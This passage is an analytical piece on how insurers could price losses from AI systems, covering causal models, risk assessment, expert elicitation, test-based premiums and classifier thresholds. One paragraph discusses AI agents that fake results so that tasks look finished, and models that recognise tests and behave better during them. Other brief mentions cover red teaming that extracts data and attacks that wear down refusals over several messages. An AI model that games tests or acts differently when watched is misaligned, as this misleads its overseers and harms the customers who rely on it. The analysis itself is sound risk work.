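An insurer that looked only at the last column would conclude that the filter cuts errors by 52%. Applying this figure to the shop, it would expect the filter to reduce losses from $200,000 to about $96,000 a year, when the filter actually reduces them to $20,000. The shop's discount would therefore be much too small.

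The type of use is a confounder here. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) defines a confounder as a variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome and does not lie on the path between them. To remove its effect, the insurer compares like with like and then averages over all systems:

P(error | do(filter)) = Σ P(error | filter, use) × P(use).

The sum runs over the types of use. The misleading figure comes from the same sum with P(use | filter) in place of P(use), which weights the filtered systems by their own, riskier mix of uses. Half of all systems are in risky uses, so the adjusted error rate is 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 0.01% = 0.055% with the filter and 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 0.55% without it, which gives the true reduction of 90%.

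With a weaker filter, the raw comparison would wrongly suggest that filtering increases errors. If the filter halved errors in both types of use, systems with it would have an overall error rate of 0.455%, more than double the 0.19% for systems without one. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. In this example, any filter that catches less than about 79% of errors appears harmful, and an insurer relying on the raw figures might charge extra for it.

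Adjustment works only if the insurer has recorded the confounder. Otherwise, systems with and without the filter may differ in hidden ways, and the raw association may not match the filter's true effect, as *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) explains. An insurer would have this problem if its underwriting questionnaire covered whether a company has a filter but not what the company's chatbot does.

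*Loss of earning capacity in Denmark* (2025), an actuarial paper on disability insurance, explains when an insurer's own data can show whether a preventive measure works. The insurer must have recorded everything that influences both who gets the measure and how they fare, and every type of customer must include some with the measure and some without. An insurer can arrange this by using only data it already holds and chance to decide who is offered the measure. It could also require filters for every chatbot above a certain risk score, then compare chatbots just above the cut-off with those just below it. Both designs are weaker if customers can refuse the measure, because their reasons for refusing may also affect their losses.

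Adjusting for more variables does not always help. If the insurer compared only chatbots that had let the same number of errors through to customers, the filter would appear to do nothing, because stopping those errors is how it prevents claims. The insurer has to decide from its diagram which variables are confounders and which are steps on the causal path, because it cannot learn this from the data.

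### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

The shop's tree has one starting failure and one safeguard. A general-purpose model can fail in far more ways than an analyst could list from memory. Probabilistic risk assessment is an engineering practice built around fault and event trees. Wisakanto and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, have adapted it to general-purpose models. They list insurers as possible users of their method, although their main concern is harm to society, up to global catastrophe.

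The assessor works through a taxonomy of the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its tools and access, and the parts of life it could harm. For each entry, the assessor imagines that feature at its highest plausible level, with the rest unchanged, and asks what harm becomes possible. The assessor has to consider harm from competence as well as incompetence. The shop's chatbot causes losses by getting things wrong, but it could also lead to claims if it became very good at talking customers out of refunds they were owed. The shop's tree has no branch for that kind of failure.

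The assessor then traces each scenario forwards from the system's features and backwards from the harm, and estimates a probability for each step given the one before. A simple misuse scenario has three steps:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse).

Because data are scarce, the assessor chooses from broad bands rather than giving exact numbers. Severity has six levels, and likelihood has nine, ranging from more than 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion. A table converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. If team members disagree, they compare their reasons and keep the highest remaining estimate. The framework's report card then shows the highest risk level found for each group of features.

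An insurer would get more use from the scenarios than from the scores. If a $10 million loss has a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, its expected cost is between $10,000 and $100,000, which is too wide a range to set a price. Reporting only the highest level also hides how many scenarios share it, but calculating an expected loss requires adding up all the scenarios. Always keeping the highest estimate makes sense for a safety regulator but would push a premium above the expected cost. When it was described, the framework was still a spreadsheet in initial user testing, with no full public case study.

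### Failures that nobody thought of

The main objection to all these methods is that a tree contains only the failures someone thought of. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* warns that a fault tree is "not a model of all possible system failures" and covers only faults the analyst considers realistic. The objection is stronger for AI. Jackson and colleagues note that the classical methods assume analysts can identify most failures in advance, an assumption that poorly fits language models in open-ended settings. Wisakanto and colleagues go further and say that an AI system can find new ways to fail by itself.

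If the tree is missing a branch, the insurer will set the premium too low. Suppose the shop's chatbot can look up customer records, and there is a 0.5% chance each year that someone tricks it into leaking them, at a cost of $4 million. This risk adds $20,000 to the expected annual loss, doubling it. An insurer using the original tree would charge about half of what it needed and might not notice the error for decades.

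The missing branch would cause a smaller error in the insurer's estimate of the filter's effect. If the filter does nothing about leaks, the true expected loss is $40,000 with it and $220,000 without it. The filter still saves $180,000, although this is now 82% of the loss instead of 90%. So an incomplete tree can give the right discount in dollars even when it gives the wrong premium, as long as the safeguard has no effect on the missing branches.

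One reply to the objection is to search more systematically, which Wisakanto and colleagues try to do with their taxonomy. An assessor who went through the chatbot's tools and access would probably have noticed the customer records. But Murray and colleagues say that the method produces a "potentially overwhelming choice of scenarios", and they prefer to model a smaller set of representative ones. Wisakanto and colleagues also acknowledge that ready-made categories can anchor assessors and keep them from imagining anything unusual.

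Analysts can also fill in the tree from recorded failures. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) built a taxonomy of failures in AI agents from 397 records in the literature, then refined it using 1,196 episodes from the software site GitHub. The taxonomy sorts failures by type, stage of the task and the ability involved. An insurer could use it to check its trees for gaps. The taxonomy would miss failures that have not yet happened, and it would provide little information about financial losses, because developers report bugs whether or not anyone has lost money.

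Some losses occur without any component failing. Suppose the shop changes its refund policy and nobody tells the team that runs the chatbot. The chatbot repeats its instructions correctly, the filter confirms that the answer matches them, and customers still get the wrong policy. Touzet and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's argument that safety is a property of a whole system, so analysts cannot establish it by checking each part separately. They suggest adding System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which analysts map who controls what and work out how an instruction could be wrong, late or missing. Analysts using this method would probably find the shop's problem, but they would still need another way to estimate how likely it is.

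Wisakanto and colleagues also require assessors to write down every assumption, so that others can see what a tree leaves out and an insurer can more easily notice when a customer's system no longer fits its model. They acknowledge that their method cannot completely account for unknown unknowns, and recommend leaving a buffer for them, but the tree can't be used to work out how large that buffer should be. In older lines of insurance, the claims record partly solves this problem because it includes every loss, even those that nobody predicted. AI insurers have hardly any such record, so for now other pricing methods are almost as vulnerable to unknown unknowns as causal models are.

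### What the 2026 workshop left open

Jackson and colleagues based their paper on a workshop with 22 experts and their own later analysis. They focused on catastrophic misuse and loss of control, not insurance pricing. Jackson's co-authors include Wisakanto, Murray and Papadatos, so the paper's list of unsolved problems comes largely from people who work in the field.

Researchers have not agreed on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk, and two teams that model the same scenario with different diagrams may struggle to compare their results. Most current models also treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. The shop's model has five uncertain inputs, which form 10 pairs that might be correlated. Ten inputs would form 45. Suppose the chatbot's error rate and the filter's miss rate are each equally likely to be half or one and a half times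 the stated figure. If they vary independently, the expected loss is still $20,000. If they are always high or low together, it rises to $25,000, although the average of each rate is unchanged. Adding correlations to the model would mean estimating them too, perhaps without any data, and many participants doubted that the extra detail is worth adding when there is little evidence.

Most of the models are also static, while attackers, defences and AI systems change. Participants generally favoured updating a model after important events, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, and not only on fixed dates. Annual policies don't suit this approach unless the insurer can change the policy terms during the year.

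They were also unsure how complete the models are. They suspected that many current methods give only a lower bound on the risk, which may be enough to rank safeguards but not to show that a system is safe. Setting a premium, like showing safety, requires an estimate of the whole risk.

Nobody has found a way to check a model of catastrophes that have not happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model, for instance with controlled trials, and measuring how much the result changes when an input changes. For small, frequent losses, insurers can compare the model with actual claims. An insurer with 100 customers like the shop would expect 400 claims a year, enough to show within months if its model was badly wrong. It would expect a claim for the $4 million leak only once every two years across all 100 customers, and by then many of the chatbots would be running on different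 AI models.

The participants nearly agreed that the field should use several models rather than seek a single best one. Weather forecasters average their models, giving more weight to those with better records, but AI risk models have few records to compare. Jackson and colleagues argue that models can be useful even when their estimates differ widely, as long as they rank the safeguards in the same order. An insurer could use such a ranking to decide which safeguard deserves the bigger discount, but would still have to choose between the models' estimates to set the premium.

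## Where do the probabilities in a causal model of AI failure come from?

The expected loss on the shop's chatbot depends on four invented probabilities: that the chatbot makes an error (0.2%), that the filter misses it (10%), that the customer then loses money (25%) and that a paid claim follows (40%). An insurer with a real customer would have to estimate them. Freddie Scarratt of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re put two options to a panel, The Royal Gazette reported: an insurer can look at lawsuits and try to work out frequency and severity, "or do you actually plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them?" An insurer can also monitor a system in use or ask experts.

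| Source | What it measures | What a claim rate still requires |
|---|---|---|
| Incident records | Harms that somebody reported | The amount of AI use behind them, and the share of harms that go unreported |
| Tests before deployment | Failures per test task | How test tasks differ from real ones, and the share of failures that lead to claims |
| Monitoring in use | Failures that somebody or something noticed, per real task | The failures nobody noticed, and the share that lead to claims |
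| Expert judgment | What experts believe a probability to be | A comparison with what later happens |

### Borrowing from human mistakes

Incident records are the weakest source for the first two of the shop's probabilities. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, considered using incident reports in their models. They decided against it because there were too few reports for statistical work, and reports about old AI systems may reveal little about new ones.

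Records are more useful for the later steps, because the insurer can use records of similar mistakes made by people. Trout and colleagues point out that a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does so, as it does with data breaches, bad financial advice and defamation. The shop's call-centre staff have presumably misinformed customers about refunds too, and its complaints log would show how many of those customers lost money and how many received compensation. But a customer with a chat transcript has better proof than one who remembers a phone call, so the share of losses that lead to a paid claim may well be higher for the chatbot.

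### Tests before deployment

Trout and colleagues describe four kinds of test. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models, which they consider useful for sorting applicants and spotting trends but less useful for pricing a specific deployment. A performance evaluation runs one system on the work it will do and supplies the failure rate. In red teaming, testers try to make the system misbehave, which gives an idea of the largest losses, for example by showing the most sensitive data that an attacker can extract. In chaos testing, they deliberately break one part of the system to see whether the rest keeps working.

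Suppose the insurer runs 10,000 realistic test conversations with the shop's chatbot. It should expect about 20 errors, of which the filter would miss two. With so few missed errors, a 95% confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 0.24 to 7.2 per 10,000 conversations. Even if the insurer knew everything else exactly, the expected loss could be anywhere from $2,400 to $72,000 a year.

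The insurer can improve this estimate cheaply by testing each step of the causal model separately. It could write 1,000 wrong answers, feed them to the filter and count how many get through. If 100 do, the filter's miss rate is probably between 8% and 12%. The range for the expected loss then narrows to roughly $12,000 to $31,000, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the chatbot's error rate. This works only if the test answers resemble the chatbot's real errors. If the insurer's staff wrote them without knowing about the outdated policy document, they would leave out the one type of error that the filter never catches.

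If red teamers extract customer records from the chatbot, the insurer learns that a leak is possible, but not how many criminals will try to cause one. If the red teamers fail, the chatbot may be safe, or they may have stopped too early. Trout and colleagues note that a system that refuses a harmful request at first often complies by the tenth message.

### Monitoring in use

Monitoring records real tasks, so it avoids the problem of unrealistic test tasks. It is also the best way to measure exposure, meaning how much the customer uses the AI. Revenue, the usual measure, does not distinguish a company that occasionally summarises documents with AI from one that runs its whole customer service on AI agents. Trout and colleagues want AI model providers to share usage data with insurers, including the volume of requests, the model version, whether the customer has switched off the content filter,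 and how often the provider blocks a request. For agents, the data could include traces, the recorded sequences of their actions.

A log of blocked answers gives limited information about failures because it omits the errors that the filter misses. The shop's filter blocks 360 errors a year and misses 40. If the number of blocked answers doubles, the chatbot may have become worse, which would raise the premium, or the filter may have become better, which would lower it. To find the missed errors, someone has to read a random sample of the answers that reached customers. About one in 5,000 of these is wrong, so a person who read 1,000 would have only an 18% chance of finding any.

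### Asking experts, step by step

Some steps in a causal model have no recorded events to count. For example, nobody can run a realistic trial of how many more companies criminals would attack if they had a better AI model. Engineers in the nuclear industry have long filled such gaps by asking experts for probabilities in a structured way, and SaferAI has adapted this practice to AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies SaferAI's six-step method to cyberattacks.

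Murray and colleagues began by choosing scenarios. Combining every type of attacker, target and method gave them 560, which they cut to nine by dropping unrealistic and near-identical ones and favouring attacks that are common and that AI could plausibly help with. In one of the nine, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its public-facing software, steals its data, encrypts its systems and demands a ransom.

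The team then splits each scenario into risk factors: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes in a year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of each step, such as getting into the network, moving around inside it and encrypting the files. Each step's probability assumes that the previous step succeeded.

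Next comes a baseline, which is the risk if attackers had no useful AI. For the ransomware scenario the best guesses were 10 groups, 200 attacks per group, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage, or

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year.

The baseline for ransomware is still uncertain despite years of data. Two of the team's sources put the share of victims who pay a ransom at about 30%, while a third found that 56% had paid and recovered their data. The team chose 30%. To check that its reviewers were reading the numbers, it falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one of them. He objected to all three, which suggests that he, at least, was reading them.

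The fourth step is to choose indicators, which are measurements of an AI system that could shift the estimates of the risk factors. The team looked at two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Both fit some risk factors badly. For example, the team used Cybench for ransom negotiations because its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well the criminals could encrypt files, but acknowledged that neither benchmark was ideal for this.

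Experts then link the indicators to the risk factors. For each factor, the team asks them what its value would be if attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. The experts discuss their answers in a workshop and then revise them privately. With ten factors and five difficulty levels, each expert has to make 50 estimates for a single scenario.

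In the last step, a computer combines the experts' answers by simulation. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many thousands of times. Each draw uses only one expert because someone who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about all of them, and mixing experts within a draw would hide that pattern.

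The simulation also corrects a mistake that an insurer could easily make. Experts tend to report the most likely value, but an expected loss requires the average, which is higher when the bad outcomes stretch further than the good ones. For quantities such as damage, SaferAI uses a distribution whose average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose a claims handler thinks that a claim against the shop will most likely cost $4,000, but could cost as little as $1,000 or as much as $13,000. The average cost is $5,000. An insurer that used the handler's best guess would set its expected loss 20% too low, and the shortfall would grow if it also used best guesses for other factors. The $102 million baseline has this flaw because it is a product of best guesses.

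### What the nine models produced

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They estimated only the small-company ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, to answer as five different kinds of security specialist, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The team also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human experts. The two groups' probability estimates differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the factors are multiplied, and the human estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times as high.

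With the best AI of late 2025, the simulated experts put the yearly damage from the ransomware scenario between $8.8 million (5th percentile) and $1.75 billion (95th percentile). That is a roughly 200-fold range, and the human experts were even more uncertain. The human experts also did not always use their ranges well. Some gave wide ranges when they disagreed with the group and others did not, and one apparently ignored a factor's baseline value and put the factor at a third of it.

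In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated damage was higher with late-2025 AI than without it. It was lower in the other two, espionage by a top government agency and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which lowered the averages for a purely statistical reason. SaferAI advises against using the exact figures for decisions.

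Even if the figures were right, an insurer could not use them directly. They cover damage to all victims together, so the insurer would have to divide by the number of companies at risk. If there were 100,000 such companies (an invented number), the baseline of 128 successful attacks would mean a frequency of 0.13% and an expected loss of about $1,000 per company. The simulated experts' range would run from $88 to $17,500 per company. These losses would mostly be claims on the victims' own cyber policies, so the AI developer's liability insurer would also need the probability that victims could successfully sue the developer. The insurer could not use the range to calculate a CVaR, because it describes uncertainty about the average year, not how much losses vary between years.

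An insurer could also ask experts to estimate the total damage directly, allowing for things that the models leave out, such as profitable attacks attracting more criminals or victims improving their defences. Murray and colleagues accept that splitting a question into narrow parts can lose possibilities that an expert's overall judgment would have included. But experts who estimate a total may each have a different attack in mind, and a total does not show how much a particular safeguard would reduce the damage. An insurer could sensibly use both, the direct estimate to check the level of the premium and the detailed one to set discounts.

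### Test scores in place of claims data

Trout and colleagues propose a pricing formula in which test results stand in for the missing claims history:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin).

The first three terms give the expected loss. Severity comes from private incident data, the cost of similar human mistakes, and red teaming. Probability comes from performance evaluations until there is enough claims data, and exposure comes from usage data. The other terms in the numerator are multipliers for the system's design and safeguards, the riskiness of the customer's industry, and accumulation risk.

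For the shop, severity is $5,000, the probability of a paid claim is 0.002% per conversation, and exposure is 200,000 conversations. Multiplying these gives the expected loss of $20,000. If the insurer multiplies this by 0.9 for a well-designed system, 1.0 for retail and 1.2 for accumulation, and wants a 10% profit margin, the premium is $24,000.

Trout and colleagues give two reasons why tests could eventually be better than claims data, as well as quicker to obtain. First, two products built on the same AI model can fail at very different rates, and an industry average would hide the difference. Second, tests are run on the current version of a system, while claims may come from versions that no longer exist. Both reasons seem right for the shop's chatbot, whose errors are frequent enough to be counted.

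Unlike the earlier premium formula, which has a CVaR term, this formula includes no charge for large individual losses. Its accumulation term covers only claims that hit many policies together. An insurer could also count a safeguard twice. If it tested the chatbot with the filter running, the measured probability already reflects the filter, and a further discount in the system term would make the premium too low.

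### Gallagher Re's objection

In June 2026, Gallagher Re argued in *Anthropic's Fourth Way* that current evaluations of AI models are not fit for underwriting. The report, written by Pocock, the firm's head of cyber security, starts from Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic released only to selected partners because of its reported ability to find and exploit software flaws. *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026) quotes Pocock as saying that benchmarks measure what a model can do under controlled conditions, while insurers need to know how it fails, how often, and whether many customers' systems could fail together.

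Pocock adds that developers increasingly shape their models around the tests, which inflates the scores. This practice may also make models more alike, and so more likely to share the same faults. According to Global Reinsurance, Gallagher Re accepts that benchmarks can help to compare models in controlled settings. It criticizes static tests of accuracy on controlled datasets, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*.

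Trout and colleagues largely agree with Pocock about benchmarks. He wants tests that use real-world inputs, include attacks and continue as models change, which is close to what they propose. His objection is a bigger problem for SaferAI's approach, which starts from benchmark scores. Once AI models can solve every task in Cybench and BountyBench, the method can't distinguish them from more capable models, and someone has to choose new benchmarks and question the experts again.

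The same gap between a score and a loss appears when testers measure how often AI agents cheat, for instance by faking a result to make a task look finished. Suppose the model behind the refund agent cheats in 4% of test runs, all of which testers designed to encourage cheating. If only one real refund request in 1,000 creates similar conditions, and 5% of the resulting cheats lead to a paid claim, the agent will cause two such claims per million requests. A model that cheats twice as often would cause twice as many, if nothing else differed, so the cheating rate could help an insurer compare models. This comparison fails if one of the models can recognise a test and behaves better during it. The insurer would then need to compare that model's test results with a sample of the agent's real work.

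Tests can help answer Pocock's question about shared failures. If an insurer puts the same 10,000 questions to two customers' chatbots and each gets 20 wrong, chance alone would rarely produce even one shared error. Ten shared errors would strongly suggest a common cause, such as the same underlying model.

Pocock also says that "if a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced", which goes too far. An insurer usually covers a product that contains the model, and a customer with access to a restricted model can let the insurer test that product if its contract with the developer allows it. Evidence from similar public models may help a little. Risk & Insurance reports that the UK AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos in tests of offensive hacking, but equal skill at hacking doesn't mean two models make the same mistakes in customer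 service. Pocock's more modest claim, that insurers without access will charge for uncertainty as well as risk and so raise costs for everyone, is much more plausible.

Independent audits could reduce that charge. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that audits would give insurers verified, standardised data for telling companies apart, and that premiums would in turn give governments an independent measure of AI risk. But if insurers base their prices mainly on audits, a low premium partly reflects the auditor's opinion, and it becomes independent evidence only as claims arrive.

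### Putting the tests into the policy

An insurer that relies on a test at the start of the year has no protection if the system changes later, so it can write further tests into the contract. Trout and colleagues suggest repeating performance evaluations or red teaming about every quarter and auditing all the controls once a year. Customers who failed would have time to fix the problem before a retest, and those who failed again would face a different premium or lose their cover at renewal. Trout and colleagues also argue, citing Szpruch and colleagues (2025), that insurers have a reason to demand honest evaluations because their own money is at stake. That seems plausible, although an insurer competing for customers also has a reason to accept easy evaluations.

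The shop's policy might require a test of 10,000 conversations every quarter and raise the premium if the chatbot makes more than 30 errors. At its normal error rate of 0.2%, the chatbot would fail only about 1.3% of tests by chance. If an update doubled the error rate, which would add $20,000 a year to the expected loss, the next test would have a 94% chance of detecting the change. The insurer should keep the questions secret and replace them regularly, because a shop that knew them could improve its score without improving its chatbot.

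The same clause would do little about the rare $4 million leak of customer records, which depends on an attacker finding a trick that the testers may not know.

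## How would an insurer price the errors of a classification model?

A classification model sorts cases into groups, so it can be wrong in fewer ways than a chatbot. When there are only two groups, it can make only two kinds of error. If the model reads mammograms, a false positive flags a healthy patient for more tests, and a false negative clears a patient who has cancer. An insurer can count both kinds of error, and the model's owner can change a single setting to get fewer of one and more of the other.

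### The threshold

A classification model usually gives each case a probability, and its owner chooses the threshold above which to flag a case. In slides from 2023, Orfanoudaki gives the example of a pathology department that sets the threshold for breast cancer software. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also flags more healthy patients.

A hypothetical clinic screens 10,000 women a year, of whom 100 have cancer. Its model is well calibrated, which means that about 10% of the patients it gives a 10% probability of cancer have it.

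| Model's probability of cancer | Patients | Patients with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 9 |
| 3% | 700 | 21 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 |
| 30% | 50 | 15 |
| 70% | 50 | 35 |

With a threshold of 50%, the clinic follows up only the last group. It finds 35 cancers, misses 65 and gives 15 healthy women a false alarm. That makes 80 errors in 10,000 cases, so the model is 99.2% accurate, and no other threshold gives higher accuracy. But a model that cleared every patient would be 99% accurate while missing all 100 cancers. When a disease is rare, accuracy is a poor measure of how many cases a model misses.

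### Putting a cost on each error

The four possible results (two kinds of correct answer and two kinds of error) make up what statisticians call a confusion matrix. *Insuring Algorithmic Operations*, by researchers at Indiana State University, bases its expected-loss model on this table, and Orfanoudaki's slides use the same idea. The expected cost of one patient is

P(false positive) × K + P(false negative) × L,

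where K is the cost of a false positive and L the cost of a false negative. (In the premium formula, L stood for the insurer's whole payment. Here it is the cost of one missed cancer.) Multiplying by the number of patients gives the expected loss for the year.

Suppose a false positive costs $1,200, mostly for further tests. A missed cancer has a 4% chance of leading to a $500,000 claim, so it costs $20,000 on average. With the 50% threshold, the expected cost is 0.0015 × $1,200 + 0.0065 × $20,000 = $131.80 per patient, or $1,318,000 a year.

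Both probabilities in the formula are shares of all patients. An insurer can easily get this wrong, because developers usually report error rates separately for patients with and without the disease. This model misses 65% of cancers, which amounts to 0.65% of all patients. An insurer that put 65% into the formula would expect each patient to cost about $13,000.

### Where to set the threshold

Consider a patient whose probability of cancer is p. Flagging her costs K if she is healthy, so the expected cost is (1 − p)K. Clearing her costs L if she has cancer, so the expected cost is pL. Flagging is cheaper when

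(1 − p)K < pL, or p > K / (K + L).

With K = $1,200 and L = $20,000, the clinic should flag anyone whose probability of cancer is above 1,200 / 21,200, or 5.7%. The threshold would be 50% only if the two errors cost the same, which is the assumption behind maximising accuracy, since accuracy counts all errors equally.

| Threshold | False positives | Missed cancers | Accuracy | Expected cost per year |
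|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 65 | 99.2% | $1,318,000 |
| 5.7% | 230 | 30 | 97.4% | $876,000 |
| 2% | 909 | 9 | 90.8% | $1,270,800 |

Moving from 50% to 5.7% more than triples the number of errors and cuts their expected cost by a third.

A clinic loses little from a small error in the threshold. For a patient right at the best threshold, flagging and clearing cost the same. If the threshold is slightly off, the clinic makes the wrong choice for a few patients and loses a little on each. If it is off by twice as much, the clinic makes the wrong choice for about twice as many patients, and the average loss on each is about twice as large. For small errors, the total loss therefore grows roughly with the square of the distance from the best threshold.

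The rule works only if the probabilities are right. Suppose the model reported half the true probability for everyone. The 200 patients with a 10% chance of cancer would score 5% and fall below the threshold. The clinic would miss 50 cancers instead of 30, and its expected cost would rise to $1,060,000. With a 50% threshold, this model would flag nobody, and the expected cost would be $2 million.

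### Pricing the bad years

The 2021 version of Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki's *Algorithmic Insurance* estimated, for a given range of premiums, how much risk an insurer would take on by covering breast cancer software. It used an optimisation method that allows for uncertainty about losses. The current version concentrates on the model's classification threshold and on CVaR, the average loss in the worst few per cent of outcomes. It proves that choosing the threshold to maximise accuracy can lead to much larger losses in bad years than choosing it to minimise CVaR.

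In the clinic's case, the total cost of false positives barely changes from year to year because there are many of them and each costs little. Missed cancers lead to a few very large claims. With the 5.7% threshold, the clinic should expect 1.2 claims a year, but the worst 5% of years average 3.9 claims. Adding the cost of the false positives gives a CVaR of $2.21 million. The 2% threshold has a slightly lower CVaR, $2.16 million, although its expected cost is almost $400,000 higher. The 50% threshold has the highest CVaR, $3.25 million.

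An insurer that cares only about bad years would flag more patients than it would under the K/(K + L) rule. For the 700 women with a 3% chance of cancer, each missed cancer adds about $41,000 to the CVaR, twice what it adds to the average. Replacing L with $41,000 lowers the threshold to 2.8%, just enough to include these women.

Few insurers should care only about bad years. The earlier premium formula has a 25% loading on the expected loss and a 5% charge on the CVaR. For a policy that pays for false positives as well as missed cancers, it gives a premium of about $1.21 million at the 5.7% threshold and $1.70 million at the 2% threshold. The charge on the CVaR would have to be nearly 200 times as high before the 2% threshold became cheaper to insure.

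Pooling further weakens the case for the lower threshold. If an insurer covers 100 such clinics and their claims are independent, the worst 5% of years cost about $1.0 million per clinic with the 5.7% threshold and $1.3 million with the 2% threshold. The same threshold is then best for both the tail and the average. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki's emphasis on CVaR makes most sense for a clinic that carries its own risk, or for an insurer whose clinics all use the same model and could have bad years at the same time.

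### The mammography study

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki propose a contract in which the insurer provides liability cover and sets the classification threshold. In their mammography case study, thresholds that maximised accuracy led to higher tail risk than thresholds chosen to minimise CVaR. In the invented clinic, the 50% threshold has a CVaR about 51% above the minimum, so the direction of their result doesn't depend on unusual data. The size of the difference depends heavily on how much a missed cancer costs and how many patients have scores between the two thresholds.

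Firms with well-calibrated models gained from the contract, and those with badly calibrated models could gain more, which makes sense because the contract forces them to fix their models. But a firm can do that without buying insurance. If the clinic's model reported half the true probabilities and the clinic used a 50% threshold, correcting both would cut its expected cost from $2 million to $876,000, with or without a policy. The larger gains are therefore probably due more to some firms' neglect of calibration than to their need for insurance, though the contract does give someone a financial reason to check calibration.

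A strict mandate can make a firm worse off when the insurer sets the threshold to reduce its own tail risk and the firm pays for the false positives. Suppose the clinic's policy covers only claims for missed cancers. With the usual loadings, lowering the threshold from 5.7% to 2% cuts the premium from about $847,000 to $278,000, a saving of $568,000. But the clinic would also pay $815,000 for 679 more false positives, so it would lose about $246,000 a year. It would do better to refuse the mandate and pay the higher premium, if the insurer offered that choice.

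The same clinic would gladly accept a mandate to move from 50% to 5.7%, because its premium would fall by about $940,000 while its follow-up costs would rise by only $258,000.

### Drift and the length of the contract

All these figures assume that the model performs as well in December as it did when the insurer tested it in January. *Insuring Algorithmic Operations* lists several reasons it might not: the patients may change, the relationship between the data and the disease may change, the probabilities may lose their calibration, or staff may connect the model badly to other software. The paper's pricing method starts with the confusion matrix, adjusts the error rates for drift, and adds stress scenarios. If a customer has little claims experience, the insurer gives that experience only partial weight. Finally, the insurer adds surcharges for tail risk and for uncertainty about the loss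 distribution.

Suppose the clinic's model drifts, so that its probabilities gradually become too low. The cost of a misplaced threshold grows with the square of the error, so suppose the extra cost after t months is $100 × t² a month. After a year this is $14,400 a month, close to the cost of a model that reports half the true probabilities. The extra cost over the whole year is $57,600, so an insurer that relied on January's test without adjusting for drift would underestimate its expected loss by about 6%.

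A stress scenario deals with sudden changes. A 10% chance that a new scanner will halve all the probabilities in July adds another $9,200 to the clinic's expected costs for the year.

The insurer could instead write shorter contracts and retest the model at each renewal. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki extend their analysis to models that degrade, and the best length for a contract depends on how fast this happens. If each retest costs F and restores the model's calibration, and the extra cost after t months is ct² a month, a contract of T months has an average monthly cost of

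F/T + cT²/3.

As the contract gets longer, the first term falls and the second rises. Their total is lowest when T³ = 3F / (2c). With F = $14,400 and c = $100, the best contract lasts six months. Testing and drift then cost a total of $43,200 a year, compared with $72,000 for an annual contract and $61,200 for a quarterly one. If the probabilities drifted twice as fast, c would be four times as large and the best length would be just under four months.

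Retesting may be less informative than this calculation assumes. The clinic sees only about 50 patients with cancer in six months, so a measured miss rate of 30% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 44%. The clinic also wouldn't know about every miss by then, because many missed cancers are found only at a later screening or when symptoms appear. The insurer could keep a set of older scans with known results and run the model on them at each retest. That would catch a faulty software update, but not a change in the clinic's patients or scanners.

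Recalibration also can't repair a model that has become worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones. In that case, the insurer has to raise the price or require the clinic to retrain the model. *Insuring Algorithmic Operations* treats monitoring, documentation and governance as conditions for getting cover. This makes sense here because without monitoring, neither the insurer nor the clinic would know whether recalibration would be enough.

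### Can the insurer enforce a threshold?

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki's contract works only if the insurer can see the threshold and hold the customer to it, because the customer may gain by secretly changing it. For example, if the policy pays for every missed cancer and the clinic pays for the follow-up tests, raising the threshold from 5.7% to 50% saves the clinic $258,000 a year and adds $700,000 to the insurer's expected claims.

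This version of moral hazard is unusually easy to detect because the insurer needs only the number of patients flagged each month, not access to the model or to patients' records. The clinic should flag about 25 patients a month with a 5.7% threshold, but would flag about four with a 50% threshold.

Radiologists decide what to do about each flag, and a tired radiologist may dismiss a correct one. If they dismissed a fifth of the cancers that the model flagged, the clinic would miss 14 more a year, which would add $280,000 to expected claims. A count of flags would not reveal this, because the threshold and the number of flags would stay the same. The insurer is covering the model and the radiologists together, so it should test them together.

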